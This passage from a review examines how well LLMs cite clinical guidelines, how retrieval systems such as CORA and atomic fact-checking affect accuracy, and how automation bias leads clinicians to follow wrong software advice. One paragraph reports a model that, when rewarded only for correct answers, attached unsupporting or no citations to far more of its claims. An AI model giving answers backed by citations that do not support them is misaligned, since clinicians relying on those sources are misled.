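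Experts' citations fall short too, so we shouldn't expect 100% from any of these audits. *Med-V1* (2026) used a small language model to audit the references in clinical guidelines, and rated only 24.4% as strongly supporting the statement they were cited for and another 29.8% as partly supporting it. Guideline writers may cite loosely, or the model's ratings may be too strict. Either way, percentages from different audits can't be compared directly. *Med-V1* did compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 with human experts, and both models produced fewer supported claims than the experts did.

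### How strict should the judge be?

Physicians accept some claims that an LLM judge rejects. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, asked two physicians to check 300 cited claims that GPT-5.5 had judged, deliberately including extra claims that it had rejected. The physicians and GPT-5.5 agreed on 91.3% of the claims.

Most of the disagreements were over claims that required one short step of medical reasoning from the source. In Chen and colleagues' example, the claim is that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no dose adjustment, and according to the source, the drug is not recommended below an eGFR of 30. Physicians accepted 82% of inferences of this kind and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%.

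Most doctors would probably find that reasonable, but it relies on knowledge that isn't in the quoted sentence. The reader has to know whether any other rule applies between 30 and 72. There is a rule against starting metformin between 30 and 45, so a doctor who read only the sentence about 30 and reasoned the same way would wrongly clear the woman with an eGFR of 38. A strict judge is therefore better for measuring what the quote alone can establish, while the physicians' verdicts better show whether an experienced reader would find the source sufficient.

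*Verifiable by Construction* found the same tendency in its LLM's verdicts. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes without seeing those verdicts. One author's labels matched the LLM's on 91% of the pairs and the other's on 89%. In every disagreement, the LLM rated the claim as less well supported than the author did. The LLM's instructions were to choose the harsher verdict when uncertain.

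The two authors upgraded to fully supported about one in seven of the claims that the LLM had called partly supported. At that rate, Claude Opus 5 would have about 46 fully supported claims in 100 instead of 37. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 30 partly supported claims from all the models together, but it suggests that the LLM's strictness explains only a small part of the gap between 37 and 98.

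The choice of LLM judge also changes the scores. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the main judge, accepted 38% of the Claude Opus 5 claims that had exact quotes, while Grok 4.3 accepted 30%. GPT-5 mini ranked first under all three judges, although it was one of them. The ranking of the best and worst models is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Products that answer drug questions

Clinicians may use these models through a commercial product with its own library and search system. One of the best known is OpenEvidence, which answers medical questions for health professionals. The company describes its LLM as a specialised clinical model based on peer-reviewed medical science, according to *OpenEvidence*, a review of the product.

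Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) found only two studies of the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information, both small. In the first, Ipema and colleagues gave five chatbots 30 questions that pharmacists had already answered. Three pharmacists scored the answers out of 25 for completeness, accuracy, evidence, appropriateness and relevance. The pharmacists' earlier answers scored highest, followed by those of OpenEvidence (17.82) and ChatGPT (15.72).

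The second study, by Surbaugh and Moeller, tested four tools on doses of long-acting injectable antipsychotics, both for starting treatment and after a missed dose. OpenEvidence was 95% accurate and ChatGPT 40%. OpenEvidence gave one wrong answer, which implies the test had about 20 questions, so two more mistakes would have lowered its score to 85%. Pharmacy Times names no funder for either study, which matters because a favourable comparison has commercial value.

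*Promise or Precaution* is a broader but less rigorous test of OpenEvidence. Eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions, and the authors rated the results themselves in 80 evaluations. They judged about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the score for argument and evidence was lower, at 75%. Searches from the United States matched management guidelines better than searches from elsewhere.

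The main concern with ClinicalKey AI, a RAG product from the publisher Elsevier, is how it describes the strength of evidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared the product with Lexidrug, an expert-maintained reference database, on 280 pairs of drugs that can interact.

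ClinicalKey AI and Lexidrug agreed on how the drugs interact in over 99% of cases. But ClinicalKey AI labelled the evidence "high" for 85% of the pairs, compared with 23.5% in Lexidrug. It also advised avoiding the combination in 174 cases, compared with 110 for Lexidrug, and was much less likely to suggest adjusting the treatment instead.

The preprint suggests that ClinicalKey AI may treat an article in a respected journal as strong evidence even when it describes only a few patients, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. Some of the disagreement may also be about what "high" means, because the researchers asked for an "evidence level" without defining the levels and had to merge Lexidrug's six grades into three. Lexidrug can also be wrong. Still, a "high" label beside a warning based on a handful of case reports could discourage a doctor from checking the source.

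None of these studies reports how often a product's citations support its individual claims. Ipema and colleagues included evidence in their score, but Pharmacy Times gives only the total. We therefore know more about how well general models cite guidelines in tests than about how well OpenEvidence or ClinicalKey AI cites them for working pharmacists.

### Sound citations, wrong decisions

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes whether a source supports a claim from whether it is adequate for the user's situation and intended action. An audit like Zhang and colleagues' does not assess adequacy. It would pass a claim that correctly quotes the metformin label's rule on starting the drug, even if the woman's order is a renewal.

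A model can become more accurate while its citations get worse, which makes its answers harder to check. When Chen and colleagues trained a medical system by rewarding only correct answers, its accuracy on exam-style questions rose from about 70% to 75%, but the share of its claims that had no citation, or had one that did not support them, rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. A second version, which was rewarded for a right answer only if its citations supported its claims, was just as accurate and reduced that share to 4.7%.

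An audit also assumes that readers compare the source with the claim. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, some doctors in the United States and the Netherlands said they checked an LLM's references by judging how reliable the source was, and that this reassured them. This check would catch a citation to a personal blog, but it would miss most of GPT-5's failures in Seo and colleagues' audit, where 92% of the citations were to suitable sources and 42% misrepresented what the page said. A doctor would have to read the cited page to find those misrepresentations.

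## Whether guideline text makes AI recommendations more accurate

LLMs generally answer clinical questions more accurately when a search system gives them relevant text, but the gain is small for the strongest models. The best comparison includes only questions for which the search succeeded. In a test on real medication records, most bad advice came from misjudging the patient's circumstances, which a citation does little to prevent.

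### How often AI advice is wrong without a source

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested LLMs on 100 cases based on real consultations in which a primary care doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions on a nine-point scale, which ran from actions that would seriously harm the patient to actions that would seriously harm the patient if omitted. An LLM then compared each model's answer with the list, and its verdicts matched physicians' about as closely as physicians' matched each other's. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated the action at one extreme of the scale.

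One case involved a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had reacted badly to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the dose more slowly and with extra medication.

The first version of the test, from December 2025, covered 31 models that are now old. Depending on the model, about 9% to 22% of cases had at least one potentially severe error, and 77% of the severe errors were omissions. The 2026 revision added newer models, and the range widened to 2.9% to 24.6%. Clinical RAG tools had the lowest rates, so the low end of that range doesn't describe LLMs working alone. Giving no advice would have scored worse than any model.

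These percentages don't predict how many patients would be injured. The researchers chose cases with some clinical significance and scored each answer as if the doctor would follow it and do nothing else. The LLM grader also often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second test, closer to a pharmacist's work, in which a clinician checked an LLM's medication reviews of 277 patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, England. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so this result is also becoming dated. The model used the coded parts of each patient's record and had no access to national guidelines or the British National Formulary, the standard UK drug reference.

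The model flagged all 206 patients who had a medication problem, and wrongly flagged 12 of the 71 who did not. But it identified every problem correctly in only 121 of the 206, and proposed the right action in only 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, it was completely right for 130 of 277 patients, or 46.9%. An experienced clinician judged that about 92% of the failures would have caused no harm or mild harm if someone had acted on them without further review.

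The 46.9% figure may be too high, because a single clinician judged the reviews after seeing the model's answers. The model was also inconsistent. When the researchers ran it again on the same records, it flagged about 37% of the patients it had first cleared.

The most recent of the three tests gave the lowest scores. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,586 decisions from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), a US group of cancer centres. The models came out between June 2025 and April 2026 and worked without tools. Each item described a patient at one point in a guideline, and the model had to choose the next step or ask for the information it needed.

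The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 37.2% of the items right, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 15.8%. For 35.7% of the items, no model gave the right answer. The paper's headline figure is higher, at 42%, because it includes 419 items based on published cases of colorectal cancer. The reference answer for those items was what the patient's doctor had prescribed, which may differ from what the guideline recommends.

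A fixed program scored the answers, partly by counting the words they shared with the reference answer. Two oncologists agreed with 93% of the verdicts they reviewed, and the disagreements were over whether an answer was correct or only partly correct. The program may therefore have denied full credit to some correct answers that used different words. The reference answers seem reliable. When two other oncologists audited 80 items that no model had solved, both called the reference answer wrong in only two.

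The three tests used such different definitions of an error that their results can't be averaged. Mistakes were still frequent in all three, and the models in the medication and oncology tests had no guideline text to consult.

### Three ways a citation requirement could help

Suppose a hospital required its software to cite the drug label for everything it says about metformin. This could reduce errors in three ways.

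The search would give the model the right text. An LLM that had learned the pre-2016 creatinine rule would read the current eGFR limits. Researchers can test whether this helps by giving the same model the same questions with and without the text. NOHARM offers weaker evidence, because the clinical RAG tools that did best in it differ from ordinary LLMs in more than retrieval. Many of these tools did better without the researchers' instructions, which Wu and colleagues think is because the developers had already written careful ones. Wu and colleagues did not evaluate the tools' citations.

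Second, the model might make only claims it can support. If it can't find a passage saying that the woman with an eGFR of 38 may start metformin, it has to drop or change the claim. The training experiment by Chen and colleagues, described in the previous section, tested this fairly directly. Rewarding supported citations did not make exam answers more accurate than rewarding right answers alone. Atomic fact-checking goes further by also rewriting claims that conflict with the source.

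Third, the system could decline to answer when it finds nothing relevant. To test this, researchers would need to ask questions that the library can't answer and count how often the system answered anyway. The audit of fourteen models in the previous section used only questions with an answer in the guidelines, and the main RAG comparison below left out questions for which the search failed.

The oncology test provides some indirect evidence of how well models avoid recommending an action when information is missing. In 348 of its items, the patient's description lacked a necessary fact, such as the tumour's genetic profile, and the right answer was to ask for it. The best model did so in 24% of these items. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also committed to an action too early in about 21% of all guideline items, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. But noticing a missing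 fact about a patient is a different task from noticing a missing guideline, so a model could be bad at one and good at the other.

If the software declines to answer by showing nothing, a doctor may take that as approval. A message that it found no relevant guidance would avoid this, but the doctor would have one more message to read.

### How CORA works

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built a dermatology RAG system called CORA, mainly for an experiment with physicians. Before that experiment they measured what retrieval does to the accuracy of the models alone. CORA's library contains 72 European guidelines, a standard dermatology textbook and 7,936 case reports, which are published descriptions of individual patients. It handles a question as follows:

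1. An LLM that coordinates the search decides which parts of the library to use. It may split the question into two or three narrower ones.
2. A search program retrieves the 50 passages closest in meaning to the question.
3. The coordinator judges whether these passages are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, it states what is missing.
4. It rewrites the search to fill the gap and tries again, for up to three rounds in all.
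5. A ranking program picks the ten best passages from all the rounds.
6. A second LLM receives the question and the ten passages. Its instructions are to answer from those passages only and to list the ones it used.

Chanda and colleagues tested five LLMs in the second role and compared each with the same LLM answering unaided. They used two sets of questions. The first came from medical exams and similar question banks, most of them public, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The second came from case reports published in 2025 or later, after all five models had finished training. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the new cases and the percentage-point gains on both sets.

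| Model | Gain on exam questions | New cases, unaided | New cases, with CORA | Gain on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.3 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 3.4 |
| Llama 4 | 1.4 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 10.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.8 | 55.1 | 65.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.9 | 46.5 | 64.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 8.6 | 37.5 | 60.2 | 22.7 |

GPT-5 answered 92.7% of the exam questions correctly without retrieval, which left little room for improvement. Its gain of 0.3 points is about seven more correct answers out of 2,207, which could easily be chance. Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, rose from 76.9% to 85.5% with retrieval.

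All five models are now old. Current leading models are stronger than GPT-5 was, so on questions of this kind they would probably gain little too. The large gains matter more to a hospital that runs a small model on its own computers to keep patient data in the building. Even with CORA, though, Gemma 3 did worse on the new cases than GPT-5 did without it.

### What the comparison leaves out

These results cover only the questions for which CORA's coordinator classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were 45.5% of the exam questions (2,207 of 4,855) and 43.8% of the questions on new cases (437 of 998). Chanda and colleagues excluded the rest for both CORA and the unaided models. The gains therefore apply when the library contains the answer and the search finds it.

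When the search fails, CORA could do worse than the unaided model, because it would have to answer from ten inadequate passages without drawing on its training. A more sensible design would use CORA when the search succeeds and the unaided model when it fails. Across all the questions on new cases, that would raise Gemma 3's score by about 10 points and GPT-5's by 1.5. But more than half of the answers would then come from the unaided model and have no sources.

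With CORA, the model received both the passages and an instruction to use nothing else, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the gain. A third version, with the passages but without the restriction, would have separated the two effects.

CORA's largest gains were on the new cases, for which it searched only the older case reports. The gains were smaller on the exam questions, for which it searched the guidelines and the textbook together, so some of those gains may have come from the textbook. This difference makes sense for dermatology, where a description of an earlier patient with the same rare rash may be more useful for diagnosis than a treatment guideline. Prescribing rules such as metformin's are more likely to be in a label or guideline, but we can't tell from CORA's results how much those would help.

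### Checking an answer one fact at a time

Atomic fact-checking starts with an ordinary RAG answer and looks for mistakes in it. Suppose a system is asked about the woman with an eGFR of 38 and replies, "Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes, and she can start it because her eGFR is above 30." The method in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* would treat this answer in five steps:

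1. An LLM writes the answer, using the seven library passages that best match the question.
2. It splits the answer into facts that it can check separately. One of them here is that a patient can start metformin at any eGFR above 30.
3. For each fact, the system retrieves seven passages again, and the LLM labels the fact true or false. It should now find the rule against starting metformin between 30 and 45 and label this fact false.
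4. The LLM rewrites each false fact from the retrieved text and checks it again, for up to three rounds.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The new search in step 3 gave better results than reusing the first set of passages. This is plausible because a general question about diabetes treatment may not find the label's section on kidney function, but a search for the specific claim probably would.

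The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, mostly on questions about prostate and breast cancer. They compared each answer before and after the check:

| Questions | Answers improved | Answers made worse | False facts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 20% | 8% | 78% |
| Separate test set | 12% | 0% | 47% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 40% | 6% | 44% |
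| Neurology questions | 10% | 4% | 52% |

The "40% improvement in overall answer quality" reported in the paper's abstract means that 40% of the answers in one of the four sets improved. One member of the research team rated that set under supervision. Four physicians working independently rated the separate test set, where 12% of answers improved. The 12% figure is therefore more trustworthy, although the tumour-board cases were harder and may have left more room for improvement.

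The method rarely flagged a true statement as false on either of those sets, but it missed more than half of the false ones. A doctor therefore can't assume that every statement in an answer that passes the check is right.

The original answers all came from a RAG system, so these figures measure the effect of extra checking, not of access to guidelines. The effect may also be smaller than the ratings suggest. GPT-4.1 gave the answers in the development set an average correctness score of 66 out of 100 both before and after the check.

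Some of the benefit may come simply from having the model review its answer. On AMEGA, a benchmark of 20 patient cases, fact-checking raised GPT-4o's score from 25.4 to 26.5. Having the model criticise and revise its own answer, without splitting it into facts, raised the score to 28.3. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, scored higher with fact-checking (24.5) than with self-criticism (21.0). As with CORA, the source text helped the weaker model more. The full check processes about ten times as much text as writing the answer, which adds cost and waiting time.

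### A correct rule applied to the wrong patient

Normand and colleagues sorted the 178 failures in their medication reviews by cause and found that only 25 (14%) were factual. The model misidentified the heart drug Monomil XL in three patients, treating it as an opioid in one of them. In 11 patients it applied a threshold that contradicted UK guidelines. A drug reference or guideline would probably have corrected most of these errors.

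The other 153 failures came from misjudging the patient, the uncertainty in the record or the way the health service works. For example, an 80-year-old woman with heart failure, kidney disease and frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four, which the researchers considered inappropriate at her stage of life. Guidelines for heart disease recommend such drugs, so each suggestion could have come with an accurate citation.

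Normand and colleagues conclude that better retrieval will not fix the main problems. They may be right, but they never ran the reviews with the formulary or guidelines available. Some of the failures they classify as poor judgment also break written rules. In one, the model started a patient on a blood pressure drug before confirming the diagnosis with readings taken outside the clinic, which the national guideline requires. In another, it stopped the antidepressant amitriptyline abruptly rather than gradually. Retrieved text might have prevented both errors, so 14% probably underestimates the share of errors that guideline access could fix.

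There is also evidence that giving a model the relevant guidance does not always prevent errors. The model's instructions included the fact that doctors often prescribe two strengths of a drug together to reach a dose that no single tablet provides. It still reported a patient's 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets as a duplication and advised stopping one of them.

A system can also retrieve the wrong part of a guideline. In the oncology test, the models did worst when they had to identify that a patient belonged in a different section, such as someone with breast cancer that had spread to the brain. The best model got 14% of these items right, compared with 50% of items that required choosing between options within a section. Software that searches only the section on breast cancer drugs may quote it accurately but miss the treatment for the brain. Zhang and colleagues suggest systems that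 pick the right section before reasoning about treatment, but did not test one.

### When the guideline is old, disputed or missing

Retrieval can't correct an outdated library, such as one that holds only the metformin label from before April 2016. If a library holds both the old and current labels, the search may return either, because CORA and the fact-checking system select passages by how well they match the question. A developer can fix this by removing old versions, provided somebody maintains the library.

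Conflicts between current guidelines are harder to settle. NCCN guidelines reflect US practice, and a hospital elsewhere may follow a European or national guideline with a different recommendation. If the software's library contains both, it could support either treatment with a real quote. The hospital has to decide which guideline takes priority, or the software should show the doctor both. Even a single guideline can allow more than one treatment. After surgery for stage III colon cancer, NCCN allows two chemotherapy combinations, and the choice depends on the patient's other illnesses and tolerance of the drugs.

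No guideline exists for some patients. Guidelines and textbooks have little on rare conditions, so Chanda and colleagues added case reports to CORA. A case report may be the best evidence available, but a doctor should give it less weight than a guideline, so the software needs to show what kind of source it is citing.

A citation can only support what an answer contains. This is a serious limit because most of the severe model errors in NOHARM's first version were omissions. Retrieval may help by giving the model the missing step. But an answer about metformin can give the right dose and kidney limits, with a correct citation for every sentence, and still leave out the woman's contrast scan on Thursday. Atomic fact-checking would also pass that answer, because it checks only the facts the answer includes.

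## Experiments on advice that comes without sources

In experiments, people who receive advice from software often check less for themselves, and many follow the advice when it is wrong. The main experiments varied whether the advice was right or how the software presented it. None of them tested the same advice with and without a source, so they don't show how much of the problem comes from a missing source.

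### Wrong alerts in a prescribing simulator

In 2017, Lyell and colleagues tested how well 120 medical students caught dangerous prescriptions with and without alerts. The students were in the last two years of Australian medical degrees and would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each worked through nine invented cases in a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe. One medicine on every list was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out and prescribe the rest. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangerous prescriptions as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant.

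Each student had three cases without alerts, and the researchers told them this. In three others, the software correctly flagged only the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one.

An alert appeared as soon as the student entered the order. It explained the problem and gave direct access to the medicine's entry in a drug reference, the Australian Medicines Handbook. Students could also open the handbook from the chart and the order screens, even in cases without alerts. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but sometimes wrong, and that they should always check them against the handbook and believe the handbook if the two disagreed.

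| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The first column of percentages shows omission errors and the second shows commission errors. According to the paper's abstract, incorrect alerts increased omission errors by 24.5% to 33.3%, depending on the type of case. These are percentage points. In the short cases without an interruption, for example, the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine rose from 45.8% to 79.2%.

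The abstract's figures for commission errors, 51.7% to 65.8%, are also increases over the cases without alerts. The share of students who followed a false alert was slightly higher, at 59.5% to 69.2%.

Correct alerts greatly reduced errors. Counting both kinds together, students made about 57 errors per 100 cases without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with incorrect ones. If every error counts equally, the alerts would have to be right in about two thirds of cases to do more good than harm. That threshold would be lower for most real software, which doesn't usually miss a dangerous drug and flag a safe one for the same patient.

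The combination may also have made the incorrect alerts more misleading. A student who had just removed a flagged medicine might have assumed the problem was solved and stopped looking.

Some students used the handbook to reject false alerts. One explained, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information." Others overrode correct alerts because the patient already took the medicine or needed it for a symptom such as vomiting.

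The researchers expected longer lists and interruptions to make students rely on the alerts more. The interruptions were dose calculations that popped up in some cases while the student was reading about a drug, and the student had to finish them before continuing. Neither the longer lists nor the interruptions had a clear effect. But students missed about half of the dangerous medicines even without alerts, and they missed about as many on short lists as on long ones, so the longer lists may not have made the task much harder.

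### How often the students checked

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the computer logs of the same 120 students. They dropped the interrupted cases, leaving six per student, and checked whether the student had opened the handbook entry that would have revealed the error. A pharmacist and one of the researchers had confirmed that these entries were clear enough for a reader to identify the error.

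Students opened at least one entry in 64.7% of cases. Eleven students never opened an entry, and 34 opened at least one in every case. The next table covers only the entry for the dangerous medicine.

| Alerts | Opened the entry | Missed the danger after opening it | Missed the danger without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Correct | 44.2% | 7.5% | 9.0% |
| Incorrect | 15.4% | 45.9% | 82.8% |

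Students checked the dangerous medicine about as often with a correct alert as with no alerts, but a third as often when the software had flagged something else. They opened the entry for the safe medicine that triggered a false alert 48.9% of the time. The alerts therefore seem to have directed students' checking towards the flagged medicines and away from the others.

Better-sourced alerts would do little about the second part of that pattern. If the software never flags metformin for the man with an eGFR of 22, there is no alert to carry a quote from the label. His doctor would have to look up the drug unprompted, and most students with incorrect alerts didn't do so.

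The students also spent less time reading the handbook when they had alerts. In cases where they opened it, they spent an estimated 34% of their time reading it without alerts, 18% with correct alerts and 27% with incorrect ones.

A lack of time can't easily explain this. The researchers set no time limit, and half of the short cases took less than three minutes. In a separate analysis, Lyell and colleagues had found that students who missed dangerous medicines had a lower mental load than those who caught them. This fits the idea that the students put in less effort because they expected the software to do the work.

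Checking was associated with better decisions. Among students who received a false alert, 82.8% of those who did not open the entry followed the alert, compared with 45.9% of those who opened it. By coincidence, the percentages for missed dangers are the same.

According to the 2019 paper, reduced checking very likely caused some of the errors. That is reasonable, but opening the entry probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Students chose whether to look, and those who did may have been more careful, already suspicious of the alert, or more knowledgeable about the drug.

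Nearly half of the students who opened the relevant entry still got the case wrong, which psychologists call "looking but not seeing". Students who did not follow a false alert spent about 30% of their time reading, compared with 24% for those who followed one, so some of the failures may have come from skimming. A handbook entry also covers far more than one patient's problem, so a student could easily read the wrong part.

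### Flawed ChatGPT advice in Pakistan

Qualified doctors with training in AI also did worse when the advice was wrong. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

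The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual diagnostic resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and, for the other half, inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers on the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each answer came from.

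The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

The effect of reading bad advice was probably larger than 14 points. The group given flawed advice still received good advice in half of its cases, so if those cases were unaffected, the drop in the other half was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, and the rest were unlikely to have been misled by recommendations they didn't read.

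But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show how much of the gap between the groups came from bad advice doing harm and how much from good advice helping. If unaided physicians would have scored 75%, for example, the benefit of correct recommendations would explain most of the gap, and the flawed ones would have done little harm compared with no advice. The preprint concludes that the errors worsened performance by inducing automation bias. Lyell and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for that claim because it included cases without alerts.

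ChatGPT-4o is now an old model, but its age matters less here than in a test of the model's accuracy, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves and the trial measured how physicians responded to them.

The trial also doesn't show that AI training is useless, since every participant had received it. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

### Warning physicians about individual answers

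Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), from the university in Lahore that registered the first trial, tested one possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians trained in AI could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and this time all of them received recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a coloured traffic light and an accuracy rating averaged from three LLMs of different families.

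The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, but the 95% confidence interval was 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small.

It is also unclear whether a red light made physicians examine the case more carefully or whether they simply followed the light instead of ChatGPT. If they followed the light, they were relying on three other AI systems and could be misled whenever those systems were wrong too. A traffic light can draw a doctor's attention to a bad recommendation, but it includes no text to help the doctor correct the error.

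### Pharmacists and an uncertain AI

Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, studied a simpler kind of checking, in which a pharmacist makes sure that a prescription bottle contains the right pills before the pharmacy hands it over. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference images of the correct drug and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist did 200 of these tasks, half of them with help from an image-recognition model.

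The researchers randomly assigned 15 pharmacists to "black-box" advice, which used check marks to show whether the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other 15 saw the same kind of check marks and a chart of the probabilities the model gave to different drugs. The chart could show, for example, that two similar white tablets had close probabilities.

The model misidentified the pill in 21 of the 100 assisted tasks. In three of these its advice was still right, because the bottle contained the wrong drug and the model rejected it. So 18 of the 100 recommendations were wrong. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

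| AI advice | Tasks per pharmacist | No AI | Black-box AI | AI showing uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly rejects the wrong drug | 22 | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Rightly approves the correct drug | 60 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
| Wrongly approves the wrong drug | 2 | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Wrongly rejects the correct drug | 16 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |

The unaided figures repeat because pharmacists working alone saw no advice, so the researchers could divide their tasks only by whether the bottle was correct.

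Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from approving the wrong drug when the AI did. The evidence is very weak. Each pharmacist saw only two such tasks, so 83.3% and 76.7% represent 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30, a difference of only two answers.

Better evidence comes from the tasks in which the AI correctly rejected the bottle. The chart raised accuracy on these from 91.8% to 96.1%. But pharmacists who saw the chart also wrongly rejected more bottles that the AI had correctly approved. Lester and colleagues suggest that the chart made them more cautious in general, which fits both results. Appropriate reliance would mean becoming more doubtful only when the AI was wrong.

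Across all tasks, the black-box group was right 94.2% of the time, the uncertainty group 93.1% and unaided pharmacists 91.3%. The researchers still prefer the version with the chart because giving a patient the wrong drug is worse than rechecking a correctly filled bottle. That is sensible for safety, but pharmacies would have to do the extra checks.

The group with the chart was also faster. When the AI correctly rejected a bottle, that group took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 6.3 for the black-box group. When the AI wrongly rejected one, it took 7.6 seconds, compared with 9.3. Black-box advice never made pharmacists faster than they were when working alone.

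Some of this difference may be due to age. The pharmacists who saw the chart were about seven years younger on average, which matters because the study measured reaction time and had only 15 people in each group.

Pharmacists in this task had everything they needed to check the advice on the screen, yet their accuracy on correct bottles was 8 to 13 points lower when the AI wrongly rejected those bottles than when they worked alone. This suggests that evidence beside the advice doesn't always stop people from following bad advice. However, the researchers took these images from the model's failures, and photographs that confuse a model may also be harder for people. The unaided tasks also used different images.

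### Would a source have helped?

In the 2017 experiment, every student could open the same handbook in every case, and only the alerts changed. In the first Pakistan trial, both groups of physicians could use conventional resources, and the groups differed in whether ChatGPT's advice contained errors. All the pharmacists had the reference image. Removing a source therefore can't explain a difference between groups in any of these experiments.

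Leaving out the source could make checking even rarer, because doctors would have to search for one themselves. But a doctor who already trusts the software may ignore a source that is one click away, as many of the students did. A bare instruction such as "Do not start metformin" might even make some doctors more suspicious than one with an official-looking reference beneath it.

The students' results allow a rough guess at how much it would help to print the relevant handbook passage in the alert. In the uninterrupted cases, 64.8% followed the false alert when it appeared. If the printed passage had made everyone do as well as the students who opened the handbook entry, about 46% would have followed it. The real figure could be higher, since those students may have been unusually careful, or lower, since one printed sentence is easier to read than a whole entry. To find out, researchers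 would have to show the same advice to similar clinicians and randomly vary whether the passage appears.

### Students, invented patients and frequent errors

The most obvious weakness of the prescribing experiment is its use of students. More than half rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair, and few had training in electronic prescribing. An experienced doctor would recognise more of the dangerous prescriptions without help and have less reason to rely on an alert.

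Experience doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Lyell and colleagues also cite a study by Goddard and colleagues in which general practitioners changed correct prescribing answers to incorrect ones after seeing bad advice.

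Using invented patients could bias the results either way. Prescribing the wrong drug in a simulator harms nobody, so students may check less than they would at work. They may also check more, because they had no ward to run, had clear instructions to double-check, and could open a trusted reference from the order screen. A doctor admitting a real patient may have none of these advantages, but may know the patient, and a pharmacist may review the order afterwards.

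The error rates were far higher than would be acceptable in working software. Among the students' cases with alerts, half had incorrect alerts, and half of the cases given to one group of physicians in Pakistan contained errors. The pharmacists' model was 98.46% accurate in its original tests, but the researchers lowered this to 79% so that each participant would see enough mistakes in a reasonable number of tasks.

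This makes the results useful for estimating what people do once the software has made a mistake, but not how often patients would be affected. Suppose an alert system raised false alarms in 20 out of 1,000 cases and doctors followed 64% of them. The doctors would wrongly withhold a medicine in about 13 of the 1,000 cases.

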